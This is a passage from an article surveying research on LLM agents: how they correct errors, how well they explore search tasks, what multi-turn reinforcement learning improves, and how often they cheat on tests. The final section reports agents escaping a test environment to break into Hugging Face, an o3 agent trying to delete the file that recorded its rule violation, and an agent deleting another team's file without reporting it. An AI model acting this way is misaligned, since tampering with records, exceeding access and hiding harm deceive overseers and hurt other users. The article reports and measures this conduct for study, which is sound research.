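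Many of the uncorrected errors seem not to have harmed the final result. Only about 7% of the τ²-bench runs had no errors or had all of them corrected, yet Li and Cai report a 33.6% success rate for the same model on that benchmark. If the two figures come from comparable runs, at least three quarters of the successful runs contained an error that the judge considered uncorrected. Either the benchmark's final check misses many mistakes or the judge was too strict.

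Human labels suggest the first explanation is at least partly right. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label the 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. In successful τ²-bench runs, 8.0% of the steps were incorrect, or about one per run.

The runs came from five models on four benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench. Two experts labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. After an error, any later step that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

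Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the experts on 81.6% of the steps, but it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of the runs. Qwen3-8B with thinking did so in 46.0%. On the longest quarter of the runs, this accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

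Steps before the first error are easy to count in the Tower of Hanoi, but in these agent runs even the best judge would often get the number wrong. Judges also do worse on long runs, so a difference between short and long runs may partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

Li and Cai's error rates may be too high or too low. The judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely tended to call too many steps correct, which would hide errors. Models also sometimes invented a rule and marked a correct step as wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra was not among the 20 models and may be more accurate, but it also had to decide whether each error was later corrected, which Fan and colleagues did not test separately.

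The expert labels also confirm that step accuracy can be misleading. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models that produced the runs but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

Neither study can show why an agent leaves an error uncorrected. The agent may not notice the error, may notice it but not know what to do, or may follow the pattern of its earlier mistakes (self-conditioning). Li and Cai cite a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing errors from elsewhere. This suggests that agents fail to notice their errors, but testing that explanation in these tasks would require planting errors, as in the running-sum experiment.

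### Settling too soon

An agent can also do badly without making an identifiable error, by settling for a fairly good option when a better one exists. *Failing to Explore* measures this with three tasks in which a model has a fixed number of queries to find the best solution. The score is the best result the model finds, as a percentage of the highest possible.

In HillSearch, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and receives the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, the model moves outward through a tree of 772 nodes and receives the value of each node it visits. Values on some branches rise early and then level off, while values on others start low but end much higher.

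In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four variables, which a random guess meets one time in 16. A model that never meets it can score at most 33%.

Each task has a simple program for comparison. On HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. On TreeSearch, it picks the next node at random but favors nodes whose parent had a high value. On MaxSatSearch, it guesses at random for half of its queries, then changes one variable at a time in its best guess.

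The table shows average scores with 48 queries, used either in one run or in four separate runs of 12. The score for the four runs is the best of the four.

| Model | HillSearch, one run | HillSearch, four runs | TreeSearch, one run | TreeSearch, four runs | MaxSatSearch, one run | MaxSatSearch, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 72% | 75% | 63% | 94% | 78% | 76% |
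| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 77% | 91% | 64% | 91% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 58% | 79% | 54% | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 30% | 91% | 91% | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 66% | 71% | 96% | 45% | 63% |
| Simple program | 97% | – | 96% | – | 84% | – |

In a single run, every model did worse than the simple program on every task. In the failed runs the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B kept querying points near a low hill, followed a poor branch to its end, or changed only a few variables at a time. More queries helped the models less than they helped the programs. GPT-5 scored lower on HillSearch with 48 queries (72%) than with 36 (85%), although this difference could be due to chance.

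Splitting the 48 queries among four runs usually helped, even though a single run could have made all the same queries. It helped because the models rarely abandoned their first choice in a run, and each new run let them make another.

The paper explains the gain with a formula. Suppose a run with a share x of the full budget succeeds with probability cx^α, where c is the success rate with the full budget and α is below 1, so each additional query helps less. If the full budget is split equally among p runs, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c/p^α)^p. With c = 0.3 and α = 0.5, at least one of four short runs succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 30% for one long run. The advantage disappears when c is high enough.

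Replacing the history with a summary after every eight queries also raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score, from 33% to 62%. But the summaries showed which parts of the range the model had not yet tried, so they provided guidance as well as a shorter history.

These results may not apply to stronger models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the study tested no newer models, though more reasoning did not help GPT-5 mini. The models also had to choose every query themselves, while an agent able to run code could write the simple program in a few lines.

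Agents show a similar habit in more realistic work. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on customer support tickets from a cloud computing service and found that they tended to close cases too early, without asking necessary questions. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than the three search tasks provide, because the tickets have no exact measure of how much more an agent should have asked.

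### Better runs without better steps

Training can make agents more successful over a whole run without improving each action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for completing tasks over many turns. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B succeeded in at least one of eight attempts. FrozenLake is a grid with holes to avoid, DeepCoder-MT is a set of programming problems, and InterCode-SQL is a set of database queries.

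| Task | A quarter of the turns: before training | A quarter of the turns: after training | All turns: before training | All turns: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL-v3 (24 turns) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

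Training helped on every task when the model had all its turns available, but on none when it had only a quarter of them. The limit on turns can therefore reverse the ranking of two versions of the same model, even when both tests are interactive. A one-pass test might also miss the benefit of training, but Zhu and colleagues did not run one.

To compare individual actions, they put both versions in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored each FrozenLake move by its exact value, assuming perfect play afterward, and each DeepCoder-MT program by the share of tests it passed. The trained version chose better actions on average in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones.

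These measures may undervalue some sensible actions. A programmer may submit a rough version to see which tests fail, and a player who expects to make mistakes may prefer a safer route than a perfect player would. Either choice would lower the score for that step but could help the run as a whole.

The trained version did better after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn, it chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT cases. Continuing from the same mistakes, it completed 51.3% of FrozenLake runs, compared with 38.6% for the untrained version, and 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT runs, compared with 22.9%. Its advantage appeared mainly late in runs, when there had been more time for something to go wrong.

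Li and Cai's results seem to contradict this. In their tests, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but hardly changed the share it corrected. Their method gives the agent extra practice from points where a run went wrong or began to loop, with hints from a stronger model. It raised the share of corrected errors by only 2.5 percentage points over ordinary training.

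The difference may come from how the two studies measured recovery. Li and Cai counted how often each model corrected its own errors, so a model that had learned to avoid easy mistakes was left with harder ones. Zhu and colleagues gave both versions the same mistakes, which makes the comparison fairer. However, an inserted mistake may be easier to notice than one that follows from the model's own reasoning.

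The loss with few turns is avoidable. Zhu and colleagues also trained models with a different turn limit for each task and told them how many turns remained. When given a quarter of the turns, these models succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often on average than models trained with the full limit, and they did about as well or slightly better when given all the turns.

### Breaking the rules of the test

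Unlike a model that writes a single answer, an agent can sometimes change the files that determine its grade. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

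An earlier example comes from *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest for examples of agents that acted against their users' intentions. In the winning entry, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 had to solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in batches of up to 25 moves. After an invalid move, the environment reported the error and restored the earlier position. The instructions required the agent to work out the moves itself, without writing a program.

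The agent wrote a program anyway, generated all 255 moves and tried to submit them. The game detected the violation and marked the puzzle invalid. The agent then tried to delete the file that recorded the violation.

Writing a program was a violation here only because a rule explicitly prohibited it. Khan and colleagues treated o4-mini's use of Python on River Crossing as evidence of ability. Deleting the record is harder to excuse than writing the program.

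This is one run from a contest with 295 entries, and contestants could revise their prompts until an agent misbehaved. The prompt also told the agent to avoid overthinking because time and computing power were limited. Turtayev and colleagues did not test other versions of the prompt, so it is unknown whether that instruction mattered. They also did not ask the same agent to write out the solution in one pass, which might have shown whether it used a program because it could not solve the puzzle by hand.

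The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures cheating more systematically. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios, based on ordinary tasks, and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

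| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may reflect only a few runs, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is far too large to be chance. The three Google models also differ greatly, so the developer is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats.

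Measured cheating rates also depend on how researchers detect cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, since the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software found, but warns that the software may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect their use.

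Undetected cheating can distort the rankings in an interactive benchmark. If a model reaches the goal in 60% of runs but cheats in a third of those, its honest success rate is only 40%. A model that succeeds honestly in half of its runs would rank below it unless someone checked how the models reached the goal.

A cheating rate does not show why a model cheated. The model may have been unable to do the task honestly, misunderstood a boundary, or learned in training that shortcuts are rewarded. The agent that deleted the other team's file could have been careless rather than deceptive. Efroni also varies how much information the prompt gives about a shortcut, which can show whether a warning is enough to stop a model from using it.

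It is also uncertain how well these rates predict behavior in more serious situations. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning sign. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that gives this view some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But that study concerns the effects of training, and a high rate on Gray Swan's test could have other causes.

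Gray Swan's rates cannot be converted into one-pass scores either. A model could describe in a single answer how it would free space in shared storage, and a grader could check whether the plan leaves other teams' files alone. That would test only whether the model knows the rule, and an agent may know a rule and still break it, as the Tower of Hanoi entry shows.
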